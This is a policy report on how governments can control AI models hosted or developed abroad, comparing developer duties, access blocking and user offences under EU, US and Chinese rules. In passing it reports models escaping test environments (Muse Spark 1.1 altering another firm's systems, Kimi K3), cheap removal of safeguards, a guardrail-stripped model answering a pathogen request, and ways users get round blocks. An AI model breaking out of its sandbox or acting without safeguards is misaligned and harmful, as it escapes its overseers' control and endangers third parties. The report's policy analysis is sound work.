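# Controlling AI models hosted abroad: rules for users, access and developers

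## How a model escapes domestic rules, and where a state can still act

An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training, and software that uses them to turn a request into text, images or computer code. Governments have begun to regulate models, as they do cars and medicines. For instance, a developer may have to test a model before release or train it to refuse to help with a cyberattack. Such rules are easiest to apply to people and firms that live, trade or own property in the country that makes them. But many capable models come from other countries, and anyone with an internet connection can use them. Governments then have to decide what to do about a model whose developer or operator is offshore, meaning outside the legal reach of the user's country.

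Over a few days in late September and early October 2026, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks, reportedly with an open-source hacking tool from China that ran on a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek. This account comes from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which, with another House committee, spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Even if the Korean police find and charge the attacker, they cannot withdraw the model from circulation.

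How much a state can do depends first on how the developer released the model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a closed model as one that people can use only through the developer's own interface or an approved API (a connection through which other software sends the model requests). An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so others can copy, change and run it.

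### Three routes out of reach

**A closed model served from abroad** stays on machines its developer controls, so the developer can read users' requests, close accounts, and repair or withdraw the model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this case with open releases, which nobody can undo. A state that can influence the developer can change what every user gets, even after harm has begun. Its influence over a foreign developer depends on what the developer would lose in that state, such as customers, an office or government contracts.

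The developer's home state has much more control. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Users in dozens of countries lost the service, though their own governments had no part in the decision. The next day the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that any firm can download and run on its own hardware. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called this the market's reply. Such a release takes more than a day to prepare, so the timing is weak evidence that the order caused it, but it does show how soon a substitute was available.

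**An open-weight model run by a third party abroad** is outside the developer's control. The third party copies the weights onto its own servers and offers access to them, and the developer can neither see the requests nor cut off the service. The host may keep the developer's safeguards or remove them. It may also have no office, assets or reputation in the user's country, and if it closes, another host can load the same weights. The law may well apply to such a host. Article 2 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers firms in other countries when people in the Union use the output of their systems. But the law is hard to enforce against a host abroad. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that traditional enforcement needs an identifiable defendant within the jurisdiction whom a court can make pay or send to prison. Without the help of the host's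 own government, the state can act only on the user and on domestic intermediaries between user and supplier, such as internet providers, app stores and payment companies.

**An open-weight model downloaded and run at home** has no host except the user. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, warns companies that if they run a model themselves, they take on the work of securing it, monitoring its use and guarding against bad output. That adds to a company's compliance work, but it suits somebody who means harm, since nobody else is watching. This user is still inside the country, within reach of its police and courts, and has often needed help from firms that the law can bind. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, names two kinds: model hubs such as Hugging Face, which are websites that store models for download, and cloud companies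 such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent out the machines. Those firms are American, so the argument applies better to the US than to a country with no hub or large cloud company of its own.

A state's options also depend on the model's size. A small model runs on an ordinary computer, and once it has been downloaded, the computer's owner is the only person left to regulate. The largest models take so much hardware and expertise to run and adapt that, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Those without their own hardware must rent it, which makes the cloud company a possible point of control.

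None of these routes depends on which country the model comes from. Airbnb has said that the few Chinese open models it uses run only through approved service providers based in the United States, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. American authorities can inspect, fine or shut down those providers, so for most purposes the models are still subject to American rules. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), an article on how far states can rely on foreign AI, makes the same distinction between depending on a service that foreigners operate and having a file that a country can run under its own control. Being able to run a model independently makes open weights attractive to criminals as well as governments. The state may also not know which models are in use. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of the American use of Chinese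 open-weight models is hard to track, because a firm can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

### Three kinds of control

A chain of people and firms connects the making of a model to the harm. Curl and Rozenshtein divide it into seven stages: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, application developers, the platforms through which an output takes effect in the world, and end users. The controls this report compares act at different points on that chain.

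A **developer obligation** is a legal duty on whoever trains or releases a model, such as testing, safeguards or registration. It applies before anyone uses the model. The EU has gone furthest in applying such duties to foreign developers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act counts a model as being on the EU market if people there can get it through an API, a download or a cloud service, wherever its developer is. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it, whom the regulator can contact and, since August 2026, fine.

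The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open-weight models. Those who release a model under a free and open-source licence need no representative unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Somebody who modifies a model takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. This threshold spares thousands of people who make harmless changes, but also those who remove a model's safeguards. Removing them from the newest model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) costs a few thousand dollars of computing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The original developer remains responsible when another firm builds the model into a product for Europe, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to PPC Land's *Commission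 releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

An **access control** obstructs the route between supplier and user. The state may order internet providers to block a website, app stores to remove an app, payment companies to refuse a merchant or cloud companies to turn a customer away. A hub can also delist a model voluntarily. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes delisting as one of its sanctions because licence terms are hard to enforce across borders.

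A **user offence** is a crime or civil wrong committed by the person who obtains or uses the model. The law usually acts on it after the harm. Some user offences, such as hacking and defamation, are unlawful whatever tool the offender uses. Others are new, such as the US offence, created in 2025, of publishing AI-made intimate images of a person without consent. A state could also punish people for using a banned model even if no harm followed, but that would demand much more of ordinary people. The EU's AI Act does not do this, and it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes from its duties on users.

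Developer obligations and access controls are supply-side controls, because they target those who make, host or carry the model. User offences are demand-side controls, as are warnings, education and treatment. ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes another demand-side control that the administration was considering in November 2026. The plan would require American companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. It would embarrass those companies but still allow them to use the models.

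Access controls are supply-side measures, even though the firms that receive the orders are domestic and often have no connection with the developer. An internet provider is part of the channel through which the foreign supplier reaches customers, and a blocking order narrows that channel without changing how the provider itself may use AI. A user who gets round the block breaks no rule unless the state also makes evasion an offence, which would be a separate, demand-side measure. The table lists the controls against the three routes.

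| Route | Developer obligation | Access control | User offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model served from abroad | Can require monitoring, repair and withdrawal, if the developer wants the market | Orders to internet providers, app stores and payment firms | The developer's records can identify offenders, if it cooperates |
| Open-weight model run by a third party abroad | Acts before release; gives no hold on the host | The same orders, repeated for each new host | The host may keep no records, or refuse to share them |
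| Open-weight model downloaded and run at home | Acts before release | Orders to hubs and cloud firms, until the user has a private copy | The offender is within reach, but police must find the evidence themselves |

### What it means for a control to work

A blocking order can end all traffic to a site and still leave victims no better off. In this report, a control works if it reduces total harm. For a block, that depends on three quantities: b, the blocked source's share of all harm; d, the share of its users who move to another source instead of stopping (a move called displacement); and r, the harm per user at the new source relative to the harm per user before the block.

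Set the total harm before the block at 1. The block removes b. The users who move bring back b × d × r. What remains is the improvement:

net cut in harm = b × (1 − d × r)

In an invented example, a service accounts for 60% of the harm (b = 0.6), half of its users move when the state blocks it (d = 0.5), and each of them does 20% more harm in the new place (r = 1.2). Then d × r is 0.6, and harm falls by 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. If the new place has no safeguards and r is 2.5, d × r is 1.25 and harm rises by 15%. Traffic to the blocked service is zero in both cases. When half the users move, the block reduces harm only if r is below 2. No block can cut harm by more than b.

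There are two reasons to expect r above 1. First, the alternatives may be worse. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that rules which bind only established firms may push activity towards "less scrupulous providers", and War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, raised the same worry about developers who might turn to Chinese-hosted services with no screening. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) mainly argues against closing off open models on the grounds that this moves the problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Second, people who go to the trouble of finding a new source are probably more determined than those who give up, so the harm per mover can exceed the old average even where the new source is no worse.

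But the new source may be weaker or harder to use, which lowers r, and fewer people may bother, which lowers d. With AI models the loss of quality may be small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones.

The formula also covers a foreign developer that leaves a country's market rather than obey its rules, since its users then face the same choice. But the formula leaves out the burden on people who were doing no harm. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported that one company tried to investigate an AI-driven intrusion with hosted models, but the guardrails of the first ones it tried blocked its forensic work, while the attacker faced no such restriction.

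### Why piracy, gambling and drugs

Most measurements of d and r come from older markets such as film and music piracy, online gambling and illegal drugs. In all three, suppliers are often abroad, with customers at home and firms in between, and governments have tried blocking, prosecution and pressure on suppliers. Each comparison with AI is imperfect. Piracy does its damage through very large numbers of people who each cost the copyright owner a little, so discouraging casual users achieves a lot, whereas a handful of determined users could do most of the harm that governments fear from AI. Gamblers mostly hurt themselves and their families and must keep sending money to the operator, while someone who misuses a model usually hurts strangers, and a downloaded model needs no further payments. Drug users have to buy again when their supply runs out, but one copy of a model lasts as long as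 its owner has a machine to run it on.

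## The case for duties on developers, wherever they are

The developer of an AI model decides what it can do, whereas someone who runs a pirate site or an offshore casino passes on a product that stays much the same whatever a government does. Before anyone else has the model, the developer chooses the training data, looks for dangerous abilities, trains the model to refuse certain requests, and decides whether to publish the weights, keep them private or shelve the model. A change at that stage reaches every copy in every country, while punishing a user deals with one offence, usually after someone has been harmed.

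In the legal study *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) bases the developer's duties on control. Manufacturers carry the main burden in product-safety law because they control the design, and model developers likewise control the architecture, the training data and the built-in safeguards. Developers also know things that nobody downstream knows, such as how much computing power went into training. A hospital or bank that uses the model controls only the setting in which the model operates.

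The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because after publication the developer can no longer be sure of changing anything. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Beijing safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai, a company that serves a closed model can tolerate more dangerous abilities in it, because monitoring and restricted access reduce part of the risk. A company that publishes weights lacks these protections and should hold back at an earlier warning sign. The framework is voluntary, but it matters that Z.ai, a leading Chinese publisher of open weights, endorsed this rule.

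When one company voluntarily withholds a model it judges too dangerous to publish, another can publish an equivalent with hardly any testing, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. The first company then loses business to the second. Only a rule that binds both removes this disadvantage, so a state that wants developers to test their models has reason to bind foreign developers as well as its own.

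### MacCarthy's case for reviewing open-weight models

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, applied this reasoning to the United States in August 2026. The Trump administration had begun a voluntary safety review of the most capable models and had disclosed little about it. MacCarthy wrote that the review "apparently excludes" open-weight models, and he traced this partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed export controls and other restrictions that some officials had suggested placing on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones. In MacCarthy's view, the campaign went beyond its aim, and open models escaped safety review as well as a ban.

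He argues that the danger lies in what a model can do. Publishing its weights is a business decision that doesn't change its abilities, so it is no reason to skip the tests. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through an outside testing firm's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. If the review covered only closed models, the government would examine 1.1 but not 1.2. Security researchers reported that an open model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, also got out of its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

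A review achieves little if a developer can fail it and release the model anyway, so MacCarthy wants the government to ban models that fail, though he opposes banning open models as a class. The government could enforce a ban through orders to model hubs and cloud companies. He expects this to push banned models into the same parts of the internet as stolen credit cards, which ordinary firms avoid. He answers the objection that only criminals would then have the models by pointing out that governments also outlaw guns and child sexual abuse images, knowing that some people will break the law.

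This is the weaker half of the case. Ordinary firms were never the most likely to attack a bank or make a virus, so a ban that deters only them stops useful work without reducing the harm. The ban's benefit depends on how many would-be offenders give up when a model becomes harder to find, and MacCarthy does not estimate that number.

MacCarthy conceded that American law can't easily reach developers, hosts and customers abroad. He proposed an agreement with China on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, along the lines of the two countries' existing police cooperation against child abuse networks and scam centres. The two governments were due to begin talks on AI safety in September 2026. He thought the US would bargain better if every model, open or closed, foreign or domestic, had to meet American safety rules to enter the American market, and that it was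 losing this leverage by exempting open models.

### How European law reaches a developer abroad

The EU already makes market access conditional in roughly this way. Duties under the AI Act begin when a firm places a model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether the firm charges for it or offers it as a free download. The Act does not require European officials to supervise training in Hangzhou or California, which they could not do.

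Every developer of a general-purpose model must then provide technical documentation for the regulator, information for firms that build on the model, and a public summary of the training content, and must have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers who publish weights under a free and open-source licence need only the copyright policy and the summary. Teichmann explains the lighter treatment by the same principle of control, under which the burden shifts to whoever takes and uses the model once the developer has given up control. That reasoning fits duties that apply after release, such as monitoring, but it is a poor reason to relax duties that apply before release, when the developer has complete control.

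The exemption does not apply to the most capable models. A developer whose training passes the Act's computing threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may designate a smaller model that does pose such a risk. Developers of these models, whether or not they publish the weights, must test them (including by attacking them as a hostile user would), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

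Developers outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Under Article 54 of the EU's AI Act, the representative keeps the documentation for ten years and answers the regulator's requests. If it believes the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the regulator why. This gives the regulator a contact inside the EU, but the representative need not hold any of the developer's money.

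These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, order it to restrict or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order ends the use of a closed model, but people who have downloaded published weights still have their copies.

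Much of this depends on what developers report about themselves. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026), in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, objects that developers declare their own open-source status and computing totals, and that regulators lack the means to check either. This slightly overstates the problem, since anyone can read a licence, and officials can test published weights more freely than a closed model. The computing total is harder to check because nobody can confidently work it out from the weights, and the exemption for the largest open models depends on it.

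Developers can show how they comply with the Act by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. According to Özcan and colleagues, it recommends safeguards before release for both open and closed models because misuse of published weights is hard to monitor afterwards. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French company Mistral. Meta had refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list. Signing is voluntary, but firms that don't sign must prove their compliance another way. The power to fine began only in August 2026, so there is hardly any record of sanctions by which to judge the Act.

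### What the developer's own government can do

A developer's home state can regulate it directly, without requiring a local representative or making compliance a condition of market access. In June 2026, for example, a US export order led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. For open-weight models, China's government matters most, because Chinese companies publish the most capable ones.

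Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, so officials must have found the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He thinks they had reason to, because open releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* adds that open releases help China cope with a shortage of hardware. In 2025 the four biggest American tech firms put $350 billion or more into AI, against less than $40 billion from the equivalent firms in China, and Beijing makes up some of the difference by letting developers everywhere improve Chinese models.

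Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change this policy, since identity checks and surveillance already cover most of what people do online in China. A cyber threat to Chinese interests might change it. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told the South China Morning Post something similar (Shen, 2026). He said that as open models approach the most dangerous closed ones in capability, China may decide, as the US did, that they are too risky to release.

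Chinese officials had been privately discussing limits since June 2026, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside the country. Meanwhile, the heads of Chinese labs were saying they felt no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after Shanghai's summer AI conference.

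On October 16, 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of the country's list of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. It would ban the export of AI-driven tools that write and mutate malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also ban the export of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Exporting technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted and require a licence.

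China's commerce ministry explained the draft revision of the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports in an interview carried by the state broadcaster's news service (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The controls apply when restricted technology moves out of China. They don't cover an online service, because it sends only its answers abroad.

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
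|---|---|
| Serves foreign users through an API, app, website or online software | No control |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No control |
| Publishes the technology as open source | Automatic licence, in practice as soon as the company files |
| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | May qualify for an automatic licence |
| Installs the model on other servers abroad | Export licence |

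Technology already made public through an open release or an academic paper would need no licence. The ministry also says it will take technologies off the list when they are no longer advanced.

One part is already in force. Until the final list takes effect, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any of the listed technologies, and it must judge for itself whether it needs to register. Licensing Chinese technology for use abroad counts as an export. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported, citing a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, that DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, had registered within a week for open release and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), by the Chinese financial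 news service 财联社.

Beijing has thus decided that it wants advance notice of such exports. It took comments on the rest until November 15. The draft makes open releases easy for now but doesn't promise the same treatment for a much more dangerous model. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column, describes the move as a reminder that Beijing can shut off the flow when it chooses.

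The draft would do less than it seems to for a foreign government worried about crime on its own territory. Its controls cover transfers of technology but not most uses of it, so they would not reach a fraudster in another country who uses a Chinese-hosted service. The ministry also did not describe registration as depending on a safety test. China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't fill the gap. They apply to open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that they concentrate on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The proposed ban on exporting malware tools is more promising, because the ministry justified it partly by the danger of such tools reaching hostile groups. Other governments share that fear, so it could be a basis for the narrow agreement MacCarthy hopes for.

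### Developers with nothing to lose

Cerqueira Da Costa describes a kind of developer that can ignore the EU. It has no office or income there and cannot keep Europeans from accessing a file it has published, so regulators have no assets to seize or contracts to put at risk. In a similar case under the EU's data protection law, five European regulators fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from internet photographs, about €100 million in all. It refused to pay or to delete the data. Cerqueira Da Costa puts the makers of DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi in the same class. He reports that 88% of Chinese open models are accessible in the EU and only 12% come with basic information about their training data.

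The Clearview case shows that fines fail against a firm that wants nothing from Europe, but not all the leading Chinese developers are in that position. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, has a good deal to lose in the EU because it also owns AliExpress, a shopping site that sells there. MiniMax registered for overseas licensing as well as open release, which suggests that it wants foreign customers. The disclosure figures date from before the AI Office could fine anybody, so they show how developers behave when they face no fines.

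Even a firm with something to lose may prefer leaving a market to complying with its rules. Meta chose not to release some of its Llama 4 models officially in the EU rather than pay to comply, but Europeans could still get them from download services such as Ollama, so the models were available there without a compliant developer. A firm that gives its models away also loses less by leaving than one that sells subscriptions, so making market access conditional on compliance puts more pressure on OpenAI than on DeepSeek.

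The size of the market matters too. A developer might test a model to keep access to 450 million potential customers in Europe, but it is unlikely to do so for a country of five million. Small countries have to rely on the tests that larger ones require, which give them some protection because a developer usually publishes the same model file worldwide.

### Safeguards that users can remove

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit, asked a Chinese open-weight model how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. Someone had already removed the model's guardrails, and it answered. MacCarthy, who recounts the case, acknowledges the objection that a review would examine a model with its guardrails intact while criminals used a version without them. Removing the guardrails takes only minutes with some models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also cites evidence that further training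 on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally weaken safeguards.

MacCarthy replies that closed models have the same weakness. A customer can weaken their safeguards through fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or train another model on their answers (distillation). But the company behind a closed model can notice this and close the account, which nobody can do with a downloaded model.

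The objection is much weaker if the duty covers something other than safeguards. When anyone can remove a model's safeguards, the developer or the regulator should remove them before release, as an attacker would, and test what the model can do without them. If the result is alarming, the developer can publish a weaker version, leave hazardous material out of the training data, wait until defences have improved or keep the weights private. These measures work regardless of what users later do to the file. Özcan and colleagues propose a version of this duty, under which developers would publish advanced models only with credible evidence that the risks are manageable.

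Such a test will sometimes keep a useful model private. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that open weights let security teams run a model on their own machines during an attack, let researchers study its inner workings, and let organisations use it on data that must stay on their premises. Some abilities, such as finding software flaws, also help both defenders and attackers. These are good reasons to confine the heaviest duties to the few models near the frontier, as both the framework and the EU's threshold do.

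Withholding a model protects people only until another developer publishes an equally capable one. If the duty binds every careful developer but misses one capable firm, it delays the harm until that firm catches up, which takes months at the present gap.

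## The case for controlling access at home

Even a developer that can ignore a country's rules relies on other firms to reach users there. Many of these firms, such as internet providers and payment companies, have offices, licences and bank accounts in the country, so its courts can fine them. Most would rather drop one foreign supplier than fight their own government.

Legal scholars developed this argument long before current AI models. Reinier Kraakman's article *Gatekeepers* (1986) discusses people who can stop a wrong by refusing to cooperate with it, such as an accountant who won't sign false accounts. Kraakman thought the law should hold these gatekeepers responsible only when penalties on the wrongdoer are too weak to deter and the gatekeepers lack enough reason of their own to step in. They must also be able to detect the wrong at a reasonable cost and stop it reliably, even if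 the wrongdoer looks for someone more obliging.

In *Who Controls the Internet?* (2006), Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu argued that states can apply their laws to foreign websites, largely through intermediaries on their own soil. Some people will always get round such controls, but a law can succeed by making the forbidden thing troublesome enough that most people don't bother. Jonathan Zittrain's *Internet Points of Control* (2003) examined control through the internet provider nearest the user. A 2002 Pennsylvania law let the state order providers to block child abuse images, wherever they were hosted.

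AI models fit some of Kraakman's conditions better than others. Penalties often fail to deter because a foreign host may keep no record of who did what. How reliably access controls work depends on how people get the model. Someone who uses a model on a foreign server needs a connection for every request, so the provider can cut it at any time, while someone who downloads the weights needs a connection only for the download.

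### What an internet provider can block

A blocking order usually gives the provider a list of sites to block. *The Limits of Internet Blocking*, a brief on foreign gambling sites by the New Zealand internet body InternetNZ, compares the three main ways a provider can do this.

When someone types a website's name, their computer looks up the matching numerical address on a name server, usually one run by their internet provider. The provider can set its server to return no address or to send the visitor to a warning page. This is cheap, and providers already do it to protect customers from malware. But it blocks everything under that name, including lawful pages. Users can get around the block by choosing another name server in their router's settings, and the website's operator can get around it by registering a new name.

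The provider can instead discard all traffic to the site's numerical address. Changing the name server no longer helps, so the user needs a VPN (a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another place) to get around the block. But website-building services such as Squarespace and Wix put many customers' sites at one address, so blocking one site can block the others too. Operators can also change addresses easily, which makes lists of blocked addresses long and hard to maintain.

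A provider that inspects the traffic itself could in principle block one page without blocking the rest of the site. But it has to examine everybody's traffic, which slows the network and amounts to mass surveillance. Encryption has removed most of the benefit, because it hides from the provider which page the user is reading. More than 95% of pages opened in Google's Chrome browser in 2024 used an encrypted connection. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, also hides the name of the site.

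| Method | Cost to the provider | Lawful material it also blocks | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By domain name | Low | Everything under the name | Another name server; a new name |
| By network address | Higher, because lists need constant upkeep | Every site at the address | VPN; a new address |
| By inspecting traffic | Highest, because equipment examines all traffic | Little in principle, but keyword filters make mistakes | Encryption; VPN |

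InternetNZ opposes blocking in nearly all cases and concludes that it would not work against foreign gambling sites because determined gamblers can get round a block. This does not show how many people would do so, which studies of piracy have measured. InternetNZ also considers New Zealand's voluntary filter against child abuse material largely effective, because most internet providers have adopted it. Adoption is a poor measure of harm prevented, but it suggests that providers cooperate readily when nobody defends the material.

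These methods work well against AI services that have their own websites, such as a chatbot on a Chinese server or a nudify service (which uses AI to make real people appear naked in photographs). They are poorly suited to blocking a single open-weight model on a hub such as Hugging Face. Because the connection is encrypted, the internet provider can see that a customer is visiting the hub but not which model the customer is downloading, so it cannot block one model without blocking the whole hub.

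### Search engines, app stores, payments, hubs and clouds

The companies that run **search engines and app stores** can act more precisely, because they know exactly what they list. A state can order a search engine to drop a site from its results, or an app store to remove one app from its national shop. People who know the address can still visit the site directly, and some phones accept apps from outside the official store. In February 2025, after South Korea's privacy regulator raised concerns, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there. Such a measure mostly stops new users. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

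**Payment companies** can refuse to pass money to a listed merchant. This threatens a foreign service that depends on subscriptions. But customers may turn to cryptocurrency or a go-between, and New Zealand's banks doubted that payment controls would work against online gambling. Payment controls also can't stop a developer that gives its weights away, because there are no payments to block.

Model hubs can delete a page or hide it from visitors in one country. This takes little work and affects only the model named in the order. But anyone who already has the file can upload it again under another name, to the same hub or to one abroad. A hub can recognise exact copies by computing a digital fingerprint of each file, but even a slight change to the weights changes the fingerprint.

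**Cloud companies** matter most for the largest models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. A government could order cloud companies to stop offering a model ready to run, which is a simple change. It could also order them not to rent machines to anyone running the model, but that is much harder, because they would have to inspect customers' rented machines and recognise the model even if someone had renamed it. Users could also rent from a cloud company abroad or settle for a smaller model.

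Control over computing power gives a state leverage over foreign developers as well as users. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

### What the United States has done about Chinese models

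Most of the big hubs, app stores and cloud companies are American, so the US government could use these controls more fully than almost any other government. So far it has proposed much more than it has enacted.

Senator Josh Hawley went furthest, in January 2025, just after DeepSeek's chatbot became popular. His *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* would prohibit importing AI technology developed or produced in China, starting 180 days after enactment. Its definition of technology is broad enough to include memory chips and hard drives made to run AI. The bill borrows its penalties from export control law. 404 Media's *Senator Hawley Proposes Jail Time for People Who Download DeepSeek* concluded that someone who knowingly downloaded a Chinese model could face up to 20 years in prison, a million-dollar fine, or both. The bill never mentions downloads,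 so that penalty would depend on courts treating a download as an import.

Such a law would mostly create an offence for users, since whoever brings the technology into the country is liable. It would also cover anyone who aids and abets an import, which might include a hub. Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, argued that the law would damage the American technical lead it was meant to protect. Congress has not enacted the bill.

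The bans that have become law apply to the government's own systems and to its contractors. President Trump signed the annual defence act on December 18, 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). Under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, the Defense Department had 30 days to remove all AI developed by DeepSeek or its parent, the investment firm High Flyer. Contractors may not use it in work for the department but may use it elsewhere. The department can grant waivers for purposes such as research and security testing.

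Section 6604 of the same act requires intelligence agencies to remove the DeepSeek "application", and any successor application or service, from their national security systems. That wording fits a chatbot on a foreign server better than a copy of the weights that an agency runs itself. The Defense Department's rule covers both. Governments can enforce such bans fairly well because they own the machines and can search them. The think tank FDD (2025) reports that Australia, Taiwan, the Netherlands and others have also banned government use of DeepSeek or warned against it.

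In June 2025 members of both parties introduced a bill to ban Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean models from all federal executive agencies (ThePrint). In November 2026 two House committees were still recommending a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure (Smalley 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

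The administration also considered trade restrictions. In June 2026 officials from several agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that Americans need a licence to export to. The White House held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on an Anthropic model's answers, and the Treasury Secretary said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Moonshot had denied such accusations. By mid-October the government had not listed anyone over the accusation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

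An Entity List designation would have done little to keep the models out, because it restricts what Americans send to a company, and open weights are something they receive. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Zhipu was already on the list when it released a model that the US standards agency called the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Sanctions could do more, because they can prohibit Americans from dealing with a company at all.

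Companies objected to the threats within days. On July 22 nearly 200 start-ups urged the government not to ban Chinese open models, arguing that a ban would raise their costs and protect a few dominant American suppliers. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a joint letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, and by July 28 it had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and Google. The signatories conceded that open weights carry real risks but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026).

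Many of the signatories have money at stake, as ComplexDiscovery points out. Nvidia sells chips that companies use to run open models, and Meta publishes weights. Anthropic, which sells closed models and did not sign, also has money at stake. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He proposed tighter chip controls, action against large-scale copying of models, and safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

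Congress has also considered helping American open models compete. A House subcommittee advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act to the full committee on September 1, 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to identify what holds back adoption of American open models and to work with companies on it, according to the Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) adds that the bill would publicise the risks of Chinese open models. A good domestic substitute would make a later block much less disruptive for lawful users, but it would not stop a criminal who already has a Chinese model or who prefers the American one.

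### The order that cut off everyone

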